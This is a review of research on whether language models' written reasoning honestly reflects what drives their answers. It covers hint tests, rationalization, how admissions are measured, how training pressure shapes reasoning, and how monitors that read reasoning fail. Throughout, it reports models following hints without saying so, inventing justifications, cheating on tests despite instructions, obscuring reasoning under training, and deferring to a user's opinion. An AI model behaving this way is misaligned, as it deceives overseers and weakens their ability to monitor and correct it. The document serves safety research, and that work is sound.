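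In 2025 Anthropic ran hint tests on two reasoning models. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. For a group of more troubling hints, such as a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude's rate was 41% and DeepSeek's was 19%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

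Anthropic trained models on questions where following a wrong hint earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. They often invented reasons for the wrong answer instead. In one of Anthropic's examples, the question asks which of four things increases the risk of cancer. A hint points to fish, and the model writes a long explanation of why fish is correct.

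A low rate of admitting to the hint doesn't show whether the hint changed the answer through the written reasoning or bypassed it. Anthropic noticed that reasoning without an admission seldom helped the model reach its answer, and acknowledged that the tasks were too easy to require written reasoning. In many of these cases, the written reasoning may therefore have had no effect on the answer, and training the model to rely on it could change that.

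Later tests found large differences between models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models and found admission rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. But a final answer is usually a short summary, so it could omit the hint simply to be brief.

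A 2026 replication covered thirty models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Every model followed some wrong hints, and every model reported following a hint more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 after the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes got right without the hint. One plausible reason is that a wrong hint conflicts with the rest of the reasoning, and the model comments on the conflict. If so, an influence is hardest to detect when it produces a good argument.

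In that replication, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often, and they rarely admitted it. But outsiders can see only a summary of their reasoning, which may leave out an admission that the full text contains.

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared two kinds of misleading sentence on 8,627 medical questions. One gave fabricated evidence for a wrong option, while the other just asserted that the option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the evidence and 49% of the time after the assertion. In a smaller set of 1,153 questions, its final responses also omitted the assertion more often, in 87% of cases compared with 52% for the evidence.

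The researchers could read the full reasoning of two open models, which left out the misleading sentence in only 2% to 19% of their reasoning texts. But a text counted as mentioning fabricated evidence even if it only repeated the claim, so a doctor could read the false claim without learning that it came from the prompt or determined the answer.

Even so, access to the reasoning helped a lot. A monitor that read an open model's reasoning, with guidance on what to look for, caught 78% of the decisions that the misleading sentence had corrupted and falsely flagged 5% of the others. It caught at most 32% when it read only the final responses.

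### Rationalization without a planted hint

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same behaviour on ordinary questions. They asked models to compare two things, then asked again with the order reversed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "yes" in all 25 responses to a question about the release dates of two films, and in 23 of 25 when the order was reversed. It supported these contradictory answers with different release dates for one of the films, *Puratchikkaaran*, whose real date it couldn't give.

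The full test used 7,400 pairs of questions, with ten responses to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched its general lean towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. In an early version of the paper, they flagged 16.3% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking and 5.3% for DeepSeek-R1.

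More reasoning didn't always help. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet could think for up to 1,024 tokens, 3.2% of pairs were flagged, compared with about 7.4% when the limit was 64,000. With the lower limit, the model often declined to answer for lack of information, while with the higher limit it sometimes kept writing until it had invented grounds for an answer.

The model may have leaned towards "yes" and then chosen a date to fit. Or the wording of the question may have changed which date it recalled, and so changed the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues favour the first explanation, partly because the lean was consistent across whole types of question and they could detect some of it in the models' activations before the reasoning began. They acknowledge that they haven't settled the direction of cause.

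If the second explanation is right, the written date was the model's reason. But the text would still mislead, because a reader who believed the date would expect the answer to change when the question was reversed. In both cases, an unstated feature of the question affects a stated fact that appears to settle the answer.

Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern in job applications. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job, changing only the name on the résumé to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. Some statements in the model's reasoning, such as that the candidate's earlier role was "more senior", made rejection more likely. The model made such statements at different rates for names suggesting a Black woman and names suggesting a White man, which helped explain the bias in its decisions.

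These statements could all be true of the résumé, just as the model mentions only real weak points in one version of the loan example. Macar and colleagues chose eight prompts on which the model's answers varied, so the experiment shows how the bias can work but not how common it is.

### Many small nudges or one early decision

The cosine example suggests that the model starts from a conclusion and builds an argument for it. Macar and colleagues propose a less deliberate process, which they call *nudged reasoning*. As a model writes, it makes many small choices, such as which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to reconsider. A hint makes each choice slightly more likely to favour one answer.

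Small changes to individual points can add up to a large change in how often a text reaches a given answer. Suppose the answer is whichever option most of eleven points favour. If each point independently has a 40% chance of favouring B, B will be the answer in about 25% of texts. If a hint raises that chance to 55%, B will be the answer in about 63% of texts, without any single point necessarily looking suspicious.

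To test the idea, Macar and colleagues collected 40 texts in which a model gave a wrong answer that a professor had suggested in the prompt, but didn't mention the professor. They copied the opening sentences of each text into a prompt without the hint, had the model finish the text 100 times, and repeated this with more and more sentences. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the text, and the increase was usually gradual. Across the wider set of texts, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

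This is strong evidence that the written reasoning carries the hint's influence, because the hint was no longer there. It is weaker evidence that the model hadn't planned its answer, since a model that settled on B at the start and then argued for it one sentence at a time could produce the same gradual rise.

Linzmayer and Elhadad repeated the test on 40 medical texts that didn't mention the misleading sentence. The wrong option typically reached a probability of 50% about 35% of the way through the text after fabricated evidence, and about 72% of the way through after a bare assertion. They consider both results consistent with nudging, but the second looks more like a late turn towards the suggested answer than steady pressure. They had no comparison texts written without a misleading sentence, so some of the delay may reflect when the model normally commits to an answer.

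Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, found evidence that a hint can influence a model's answer before the model starts writing. They trained a classifier to predict whether a model would switch to a hinted answer, using only its activations from before it had written anything. Across three small models, on texts that didn't explicitly mention the hint, the classifier did about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the whole text. They describe the behaviour as rationalizing a predetermined answer.

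Even if the classifier can predict an answer early, the model may not have chosen it yet. A model is probably easiest to nudge when it is unsure, and the classifier may have been detecting that uncertainty. GPT-5 nano is also a small model, so matching it isn't a very demanding test.

Another of their results fits less well with steady nudging. They trained classifiers on activations from different points in the text to identify which option the hint had named. Accuracy was high at the beginning, fell almost to chance in the middle and rose again near the end. If the hint affected every sentence, we might expect its content to be detectable throughout. But a transformer can attend to the hint again at any point, so the classifiers could have missed a weak or occasional influence.

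The two accounts may describe different cases. The cosine example involved working backwards from a known target, while a résumé offers many small choices and no calculation to reverse. This difference matters more for detecting unstated reasons than for judging whether the stated reasoning is honest. An auditor might detect an early decision by reading activations before the model writes, but would need to compare many texts to find a slight bias in what the model mentions.

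Supporters of the nudging account also argue that models omit hints because mentioning them usually serves no purpose. Writing down an intermediate result helps with the next step of a calculation, but writing "the professor said B" often doesn't. If they are right, forcing a model to rely on its text would encourage it to write down useful results, but not what influenced them.

### What counts as an admission

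Hint tests have their critics. Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that an omission can make a text incomplete without making it false, tested whether models would mention more hints if they had more chances to. They generated 128 responses to each question, kept the n responses that followed the hint and counted the c responses among them that mentioned it. They then calculated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention it:

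faithful@k = E[1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With the professor hint, the score for Gemma 3 4B rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. With metadata or black squares, extra responses made little difference.

They expected the score to rise with k if omissions were due to incompleteness and to stay flat if the model was unfaithful. But any model that sometimes mentions a hint is more likely to mention it at least once in sixteen responses than in one. If each response has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in sixteen is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. Someone who reads a single response would still see no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

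Repeated sampling could therefore help audit some influences, but it doesn't make the other responses honest. The version of the paper published in 2026 also covers reasoning models. In it, Zaman and Srivastava "do not claim all CoTs are faithful", only that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove a CoT unfaithful.

Admission rates also depend on the method used to detect admissions. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases from the twelve-model study. A keyword search found admissions in 74.4% of them. The rate rose to 82.6% when a panel of language models reviewed the cases that the search had missed. Claude Sonnet 4, judging every case on its own, found them in 69.7%. The table shows the rates from the last two methods for each type of hint.

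| Hint | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone suggests an answer | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| An earlier reply gives an answer | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| Metadata gives the answer | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| Leaked scoring code gives the answer | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| Unauthorised access reveals the answer | 88.4 | 79.4 |

For suggested answers, the two methods agreed in 56.5% of cases. Given how often each found an admission, they would have agreed in about 53.7% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, is (56.5 − 53.7) / (100 − 53.7), or about 0.06. The choice of method also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve with keywords and the panel, but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4.

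Young attributes these differences mainly to what the classifiers count. A keyword search looks for any mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the text presented the hint as a reason for the answer. In one case from the thirty-model replication, DeepSeek-R1 analysed a contract-law question at length, then wrote that the metadata also gave B and added "so that confirms". Claude 3 Opus classified this as an admission of relying on the hint, while Claude Opus 4.8 did not.

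An honest explanation must mention what influenced the answer and describe that influence accurately. If a professor's suggestion decided the model's answer, an explanation that mentions the suggestion but presents the answer as independently reached is false. Even so, any mention of the suggestion may be enough to prompt a person monitoring the model to look more closely.

Anthropic's 39% for DeepSeek-R1 is therefore hard to compare with Young's 94.8% with keywords and the panel and 74.8% with Claude Sonnet 4. The prompts and model versions also differed. The thirty-model replication got a result close to Anthropic's when Claude 3 Opus was the judge, and a much higher one when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same texts. These disagreements make any single rate unreliable, but they don't undermine the finding that hints change answers, because researchers can measure that without interpreting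 the text.

### Tasks that resist misleading cues

A false hint may influence a model less when the model has to work out its answer in writing. A five-week student project tested this on three small models. A false hint changed at most 2.2% of answers to GSM8K maths problems, but between 4% and 41% of answers to general-knowledge and common-sense questions. Only 13 of the 1,500 maths answers changed, too few to determine whether models are more honest about hints on tasks that require written steps.

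The comparison was also flawed because the maths suggestions named a number, while the others named the letter of an option. Mirtaheri and Belkin provide better evidence because all their questions were multiple choice and they suggested every option in turn. Models resisted hints most often on AQuA's algebra problems, and switched to the hinted answer considerably more often on common-sense questions.

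But algebra also differs from common sense in that a model can check a suggested answer by doing the calculation. Neither experiment separates the effect of being able to check the result from the effect of needing to write the steps. The cosine problem suggests that being able to check matters a great deal, because it required a calculation the model couldn't do, and the hint determined the number it wrote.

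Difficulty alone doesn't stop a model from following hints either. In the thirty-model replication, almost every model followed wrong hints more often on graduate-level science questions than on the broader, generally easier questions in MMLU. Anthropic also found that models were less likely to admit they had followed a hint when the question was harder.

Training can weaken resistance even on tasks that a model can calculate, as it did with Jia and colleagues' hinted arithmetic problems.

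## Whether training for reliance favours honest reasoning or a convincing substitute

Any method that forces a model's answer to follow its written reasoning can still leave an unstated influence in place, because the influence can lead the model to write a plausible argument for the answer. A developer who rewards reliance therefore needs to know which kinds of reasoning the reward will make more common. The comparison below is based on analysis, not experiments.

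### Four models with the same score

Suppose the bank's staff always refused applicants in group 1 and approved everyone else, and the bank trains its loan model to match those decisions. Four versions of the model match every past decision but write different text. To measure how much each version relies on its text, the developer replaces each text with one that the same version wrote for an applicant in the other group, and counts how often the decision changes.

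| Version | Text for group 1 | Text for group 0 | Decisions matched | Decisions that change with the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | "the applicant is in group 1" | "the applicant is in group 0" | 100% | 100% |
| Encoded | "the file is complete" | "the file is in order" | 100% | 100% |
| Rationalizing | "income too low" | "income sufficient" | 100% | 100% |
| Bypass | "I have considered the application" | "I have considered the application" | 100% | 0% |

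Let the reward be

R = T + λD

where T is the share of decisions matched, D is the share that change with the text, and λ is a positive number that sets how much reliance counts. The honest, encoded and rationalizing versions all earn 1 + λ, while the bypass version earns 1. Raising λ puts bypass further behind but leaves the other three level.

A bottleneck produces the same ranking. Once the application is removed, the honest, encoded and rationalizing texts each determine the decision, so the log probability of the right decision is ln 1 = 0. The bypass text leaves two equally likely decisions, so the log probability is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mutual-information reward is zero for all four versions, because it compares several texts about one application and each version always writes the same text for the same applicant.

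Equal reward doesn't make honest reasoning and rationalization equally likely, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes at least occasionally. Suppose that before training, 55% of a model's texts have no effect on the decision, 40% rationalize it and 5% give the true reason. If training eliminates the texts that have no effect and keeps the ratio between the other two kinds, 89% of texts will rationalize and 11% will be honest. The share of honest texts would more than double overall, but it would stay at one in nine among the texts that determine the decision.

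Anwar and colleagues explain the general problem by treating the chain of thought as an intermediate product. Training shapes it to help produce a high-scoring output, and a monitor later uses it for a different purpose. Training does not reward preserving a distinction that matters only to the monitor, such as whether a refusal was based on income or group membership, so other pressures determine whether the chain of thought keeps it.

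### Staying close to ordinary language

If a code and plain wording would otherwise score equally, a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its original behaviour, makes the code score lower. Suppose the original model would write "income too low" for 40% of group 1 applicants, mention the group for 5%, and use the coded sentence for one in 10,000. With the multiplier of 0.1 that Viteri and colleagues use, the penalty for always writing the coded sentence would be about 0.92, compared with 0.30 for always mentioning the group and only 0.09 for always writing "income too low".

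The penalty therefore favours rationalization over honesty in this example. It would favour honesty only if the true reason appeared more often than the false one in the original model's stated reasoning. That seems unlikely in cases of discrimination, since people seldom write down that they refused someone because of the group they belong to.

Researchers have seen a KL penalty make reasoning less honest. They trained Olmo 3 32B, an open model, on programming problems that it could solve less than 2% of the time. The prompt described ways to cheat on the tests and asked the model not to use them, but it learned to cheat anyway. Its reasoning matched its code less often when training included the penalty, and this held across repeated runs. A second model, Qwen 2.5 32B, often wrote mismatched reasoning even without the penalty and almost always did with it. Applying the penalty only to the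 final code roughly halved the mismatches.

The cheats were probably simple enough for the model to use without working them out in the text. If so, writing about them would not have increased its reward, while the penalty favoured reasoning similar to what the original model would write about a programming problem. A reliance reward would discourage leaving the cheat out, because reasoning about a genuine solution doesn't naturally lead to a cheat. But the model could satisfy that reward by writing the cheat into its reasoning and calling it a correction, as happened with lookup tables in Jia and colleagues' code-repair experiment.

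### When the problem is hard

On a hard problem, the task score can favour honest reasoning over rationalization. Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right when it works through the problem in writing, but only 30% when it picks an answer first and then argues for it. The honest version earns 0.9 + λ and the rationalizing version 0.3 + λ. Encoded working could match the honest version's score, but a KL penalty would discourage the encoding. The task score and the KL penalty together therefore favour readable working on a hard problem with no hint in the question.

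This is the best reason to expect reliance training to produce honest text. Barez and colleagues also think that reasoning can be more faithful on challenging tasks, and they propose identifying those tasks. But according to *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), even text that a model needs may leave out relevant computation.

Difficulty can also reduce honesty. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models with ordinary reinforcement learning. They then added hints to questions and had a monitor read the reasoning to judge whether the hint had influenced the answer. Their score is the share of influenced answers the monitor catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it clears, so a monitor that catches 60% and clears 90% scores 0.54.

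After 400 steps of training on maths problems, the smaller model averaged 0.39 when the problems were easy for it, 0.36 when they were mixed, and 0.21 when they were hard. Both models were also harder to monitor on harder test questions. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model rarely solves hard training problems, so training has little to reinforce. On hard test questions, it may fall back on the hint without saying so.

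Harder problems therefore favour honest reasoning only while the model can solve them by writing out its working. When a problem is too hard for that, following the hint may be the only way to get the answer right, and an argument for the hinted answer gets the same reliance reward as real working.

### Openness without more reliance

Earlier work found that monitorability often improves early in ordinary reinforcement learning, even though it isn't rewarded. Xiong and colleagues show that this improvement depends heavily on the training data. Training on instructions with checkable requirements raised the monitorability score by up to 0.17 in the first 300 steps, while training on science questions raised it by 0.06. Models trained on maths gained 0.11 and then lost some of it.

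Monitorability didn't reliably improve with performance. Letting the smaller model write up to 8,192 tokens during training instead of 4,096 slightly improved its performance but lowered its average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29.

Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability was lower when a model's answer attended more to its reasoning, and higher when the answer and the reasoning both attended more to the prompt. This is the opposite of what we would expect if openness came from reliance. Monitorability was also higher when the model's responses were less varied.

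Attention is weak evidence of what causes an answer, as the researchers acknowledge. The hints were also in the prompt, so a model that attends to the prompt may mention them more often without being more open about anything else. In a separate test, the researchers changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and checked whether the answer followed. For the larger model, Qwen3-4B, this measure of reliance rose and fell with monitorability on most tasks, but the match was less consistent for the smaller model. Raising reliance may still make models more open, but these results show that hint tests can improve for other reasons.

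### Rewards for how the text looks

Developers may also reward the text itself, for example because they want it to be short, polite or free of objectionable content. In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, Max Kaufmann, David Lindner and colleagues (2026) offer a way to predict when this is safe. They split the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the text:

R = R_out + R_cot

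The two parts conflict if text that scores well on R_cot can't describe the computation the model needs to score well on R_out. In that case, Kaufmann and colleagues predict that training will make the reasoning obscure or unfaithful. The parts are aligned if describing that computation raises the score on R_cot, and orthogonal if R_cot doesn't affect whether the model can describe it.

The loan model needs the applicant's group to match past decisions, so a penalty c for any mention of group reduces the honest version's reward to 1 + λ − c, while the encoded and rationalizing versions still earn 1 + λ. Penalizing unwanted thoughts can teach a model to hide them while still acting on them.

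Rewarding reliance makes this conflict worse in one respect. Without that reward (λ = 0), the model could avoid the penalty for bad-looking reasoning by writing bland text that played no part in its decision, and the text would at least not give a false reason. With the reward, bland text forfeits λ, so the model scores better with a code or a rationalization. If training also keeps the text close to ordinary language, a rationalization is the better option of the two. A developer who rewards reliance and penalizes bad-looking reasoning therefore selects for the convincing substitute.

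A reward aligned with the task can instead make reasoning more faithful. When the researchers who trained Olmo 3 added a small penalty for reasoning that didn't match the code, the reasoning became faithful even with the KL penalty still in place. But the same language-model judge applied the added penalty and measured faithfulness, so the model may partly have learned to produce reasoning that this judge accepts.

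A reward unrelated to honesty can still remove useful information from a model's reasoning. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning. Another model rated the texts from 0 to 4 on whether they contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output and whether a person could understand them. On science questions, the average combined rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Their mutual-information training then recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME maths problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss. These ratings measure whether a text looks complete, so a thorough rationalization could score 4.

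OpenAI reported in 2026 that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought when asked to, and argued that this limitation is good for safety. The finding is reassuring because it suggests that models may have trouble deliberately producing a convincing substitute for honest reasoning. But training can shape a model's reasoning text in ways the model can't manage on request. OpenAI's system card for the later GPT-6 Astra also reports lower monitorability than in earlier models.

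### Accidental grading

Developers can unintentionally influence a model's stated reasoning during training. OpenAI discovered that it had given the reasoning to some of the language models it used to grade outputs during reinforcement learning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader with access to the reasoning scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI concluded that this was unlikely to have done much harm, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses the evidence.

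OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and that OpenAI's measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure. Redwood's reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI, and says the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

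The rest of the concern is about things a model rarely mentions. Suppose it refers to power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader gives only those attempts a worse score. That would be 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review mistakenly gives 150 in a million.) The model could learn to stop mentioning those goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, so the general measure of monitorability wouldn't change.

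Whether so few attempts could have this effect depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI hasn't published. The reviewer argues that even the review's fraction of the run may involve more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment on how quickly such training damages monitorability. Correcting the arithmetic error makes that comparison ten times less favourable to the reviewer's argument, but doesn't settle the question.

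OpenAI also tested different amounts of deliberate pressure on the reasoning. All but one of these experiments affected more attempts than the accident had in any released model, and the properties that OpenAI measured didn't change substantially. The reviewer finds this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but notes that rare remarks about bad goals might disappear at a different rate. The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the accident suppressed such remarks or other concerning ones.

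A model affected in this way would probably still reveal a harmful plan when it tried to carry it out. But its reasoning would no longer provide early evidence that it had bad goals. Reliance tests wouldn't detect this loss, because the remaining text could still determine every answer.

Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing the reasoning to training pressure in 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* pointed out that Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning in its risk report, so protecting it was not a top priority. It also praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, before OpenAI disclosed its own accident. Outsiders evidently can't tell from a model's behaviour alone whether its reasoning was kept free of this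 pressure.

Avoiding all grading of the reasoning wouldn't remove the pressure either. Redwood Research suggests that other influences may matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. New models learn partly from the outputs of earlier ones and may inherit their habits. Nathaniel Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) also found that supervising only a model's outputs can teach it to obscure its reasoning, and that this can carry over to tasks outside the training. If the bank penalized the loan model for mentioning applicants' group in letters to them, the model might stop mentioning it in its reasoning too.

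### What reliance is worth without honesty

The measured gains in reliance are modest for models that had not been degraded first. When Anwar and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on ethical judgements with a cue, the share of texts with at least one step that affected the answer rose from 24% before training to 32% after. But the 95% intervals overlap considerably, at 16–33% before and 23–41% after.

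The average text also grew from 35 sentences to 78, while the proportion of stretches that were consequential fell from 8.6% to 5.9%. Longer texts could therefore explain the whole increase.

The results were better for GPT-OSS-120B after the training that had shortened its reasoning. The proportion of consequential stretches rose from 26.4% to 32.5% or 30.7%, depending on how far the training let the model's outputs change, although the intervals for these figures overlap too. Anwar and colleagues found that longer texts didn't account for the increase.

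A model's reliance on its stated reasoning can still be valuable when that reasoning is dishonest. The most direct benefit is that unstated factors can then influence the answer only by shaping that reasoning.

A greater benefit is that people can change the outcome by changing the text. Suppose the bank adds a program that checks every statement about income against the application and corrects it before the decision. The text for a group 1 applicant with a high income now reads "income sufficient" and leads to an approval, while the text for a group 0 applicant with a low income reads "income too low" and leads to a refusal. Every decision now depends on income rather than group, even though the model's reasoning never mentioned using group. If the model did not rely on its text, the corrections would not change its decisions.

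This works only if the program can check the statements and the misleading ones are false. It wouldn't help with the loan model that chooses which of an applicant's true weak points to mention. The bank could require that model's texts to list the same kinds of facts about every applicant, which would give the model less room to choose.

Corrections may also work better early in the text. When Jia and Mu altered a step a quarter of the way through a model's reasoning, 33.5% of the final answers were wrong, compared with 22.5% when they altered one three-quarters of the way through. They warn that on hard tasks, where errors are most likely to spread, a monitor has the least time to intervene before the model follows a bad step to its conclusion. This is a serious problem for anyone correcting reasoning as the model writes it. It matters less if the agent needs approval before it acts, because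 a monitor can read the whole text first and block the action.

Jia and colleagues found that reliance training also made models mention hints and show lookup tables more often, although in these cases the shortcut supplied the content of the answer. When the stated steps affect the answer, a reader at least knows some of what produced it. Barez and colleagues call this partial transparency and consider it better than text with irrelevant steps, even if important causes are missing.

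### Rewarding text for what it lets a reader predict

Where training for reliance rewards honest reasoning and a convincing substitute equally, a developer can favour honesty by also rewarding counterfactual simulatability, which is how well the text helps a reader predict the model's answer to a changed question. If the model decides by the applicant's group, "The applicant is in group 1" passes this test, "income too low" fails it, and "the file is complete" leaves the reader guessing.

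*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* turns this idea into a training method. Hase and Potts add a cue to a question, such as the user's opinion, and run the model with and without it. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and answer given with the cue and predicts the answer given without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the model being trained rewrites its reasoning to state that the cue influenced it, with up to ten attempts to write a version that lets the simulator predict correctly. Training then makes reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely and reasoning that misled the simulator less likely.

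A model can't succeed by always blaming the cue, because the simulator would then wrongly predict a different answer whenever the cue had made no difference. The main score reflects this:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false-alarm rate))

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator identifies. If every text contained an admission of influence, recall and the false-alarm rate would both be 100%, and the score would be zero.

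Hase and Potts trained GPT-OSS-120B on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law, which raised this score by 31 to 48 percentage points. On the logic questions, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator that saw only the answers hardly improved, so the gain came from the text. Training worked much better than asking models to be faithful, or even describing the test to them.

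In one example, training made the model's deference to the user visible in its reasoning but didn't stop it. The user asked whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last doughnut and added that they thought it wasn't. The model agreed before and after training, although it gave the opposite answer when the user offered no opinion. Before training, its reasoning didn't give the user's opinion as the reason for its answer. Afterwards, it argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective".

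Rewriting also worked better than reinforcement learning on the same score. In about two hours it reached a level that took reinforcement learning more than ten, and it scored 81% against about 67% on kinds of cue that the model hadn't trained on. Honest reasoning doesn't have to be longer, since rewriting left the average length of the text almost unchanged, while reinforcement learning raised it from 137 words to 187.

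The gains were much smaller, about two percentage points in the simulator's accuracy, when a language model generated more varied changes to the questions, such as asking about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least". On two of the four sets, accuracy rose because the model's answers had become more predictable, not because its text had become more informative. Hase and Potts also found that gains from training on cues did not transfer to these varied questions, or vice versa.

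The training barely helped with cues against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. The model seems to have learned to report only particular kinds of influence. Hase and Potts suggest that language models handle negation badly. According to Barez and colleagues, an earlier attempt by Tanneru and colleagues to train for faithful reasoning was also only partly successful, because models often went back to plausible but false explanations on complex problems.

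This reward doesn't replace reliance, because a text can accurately predict the model's behaviour even if the answer doesn't depend on that text. It is also a reward on the text, so it would conflict with any other reward that discouraged the model from admitting what influenced it. It also tests only the changes the developer thinks to make. If the bank changed only applicants' addresses, the explanation "income too low" would pass every time, because a reader would correctly predict that the decision would stay the same.
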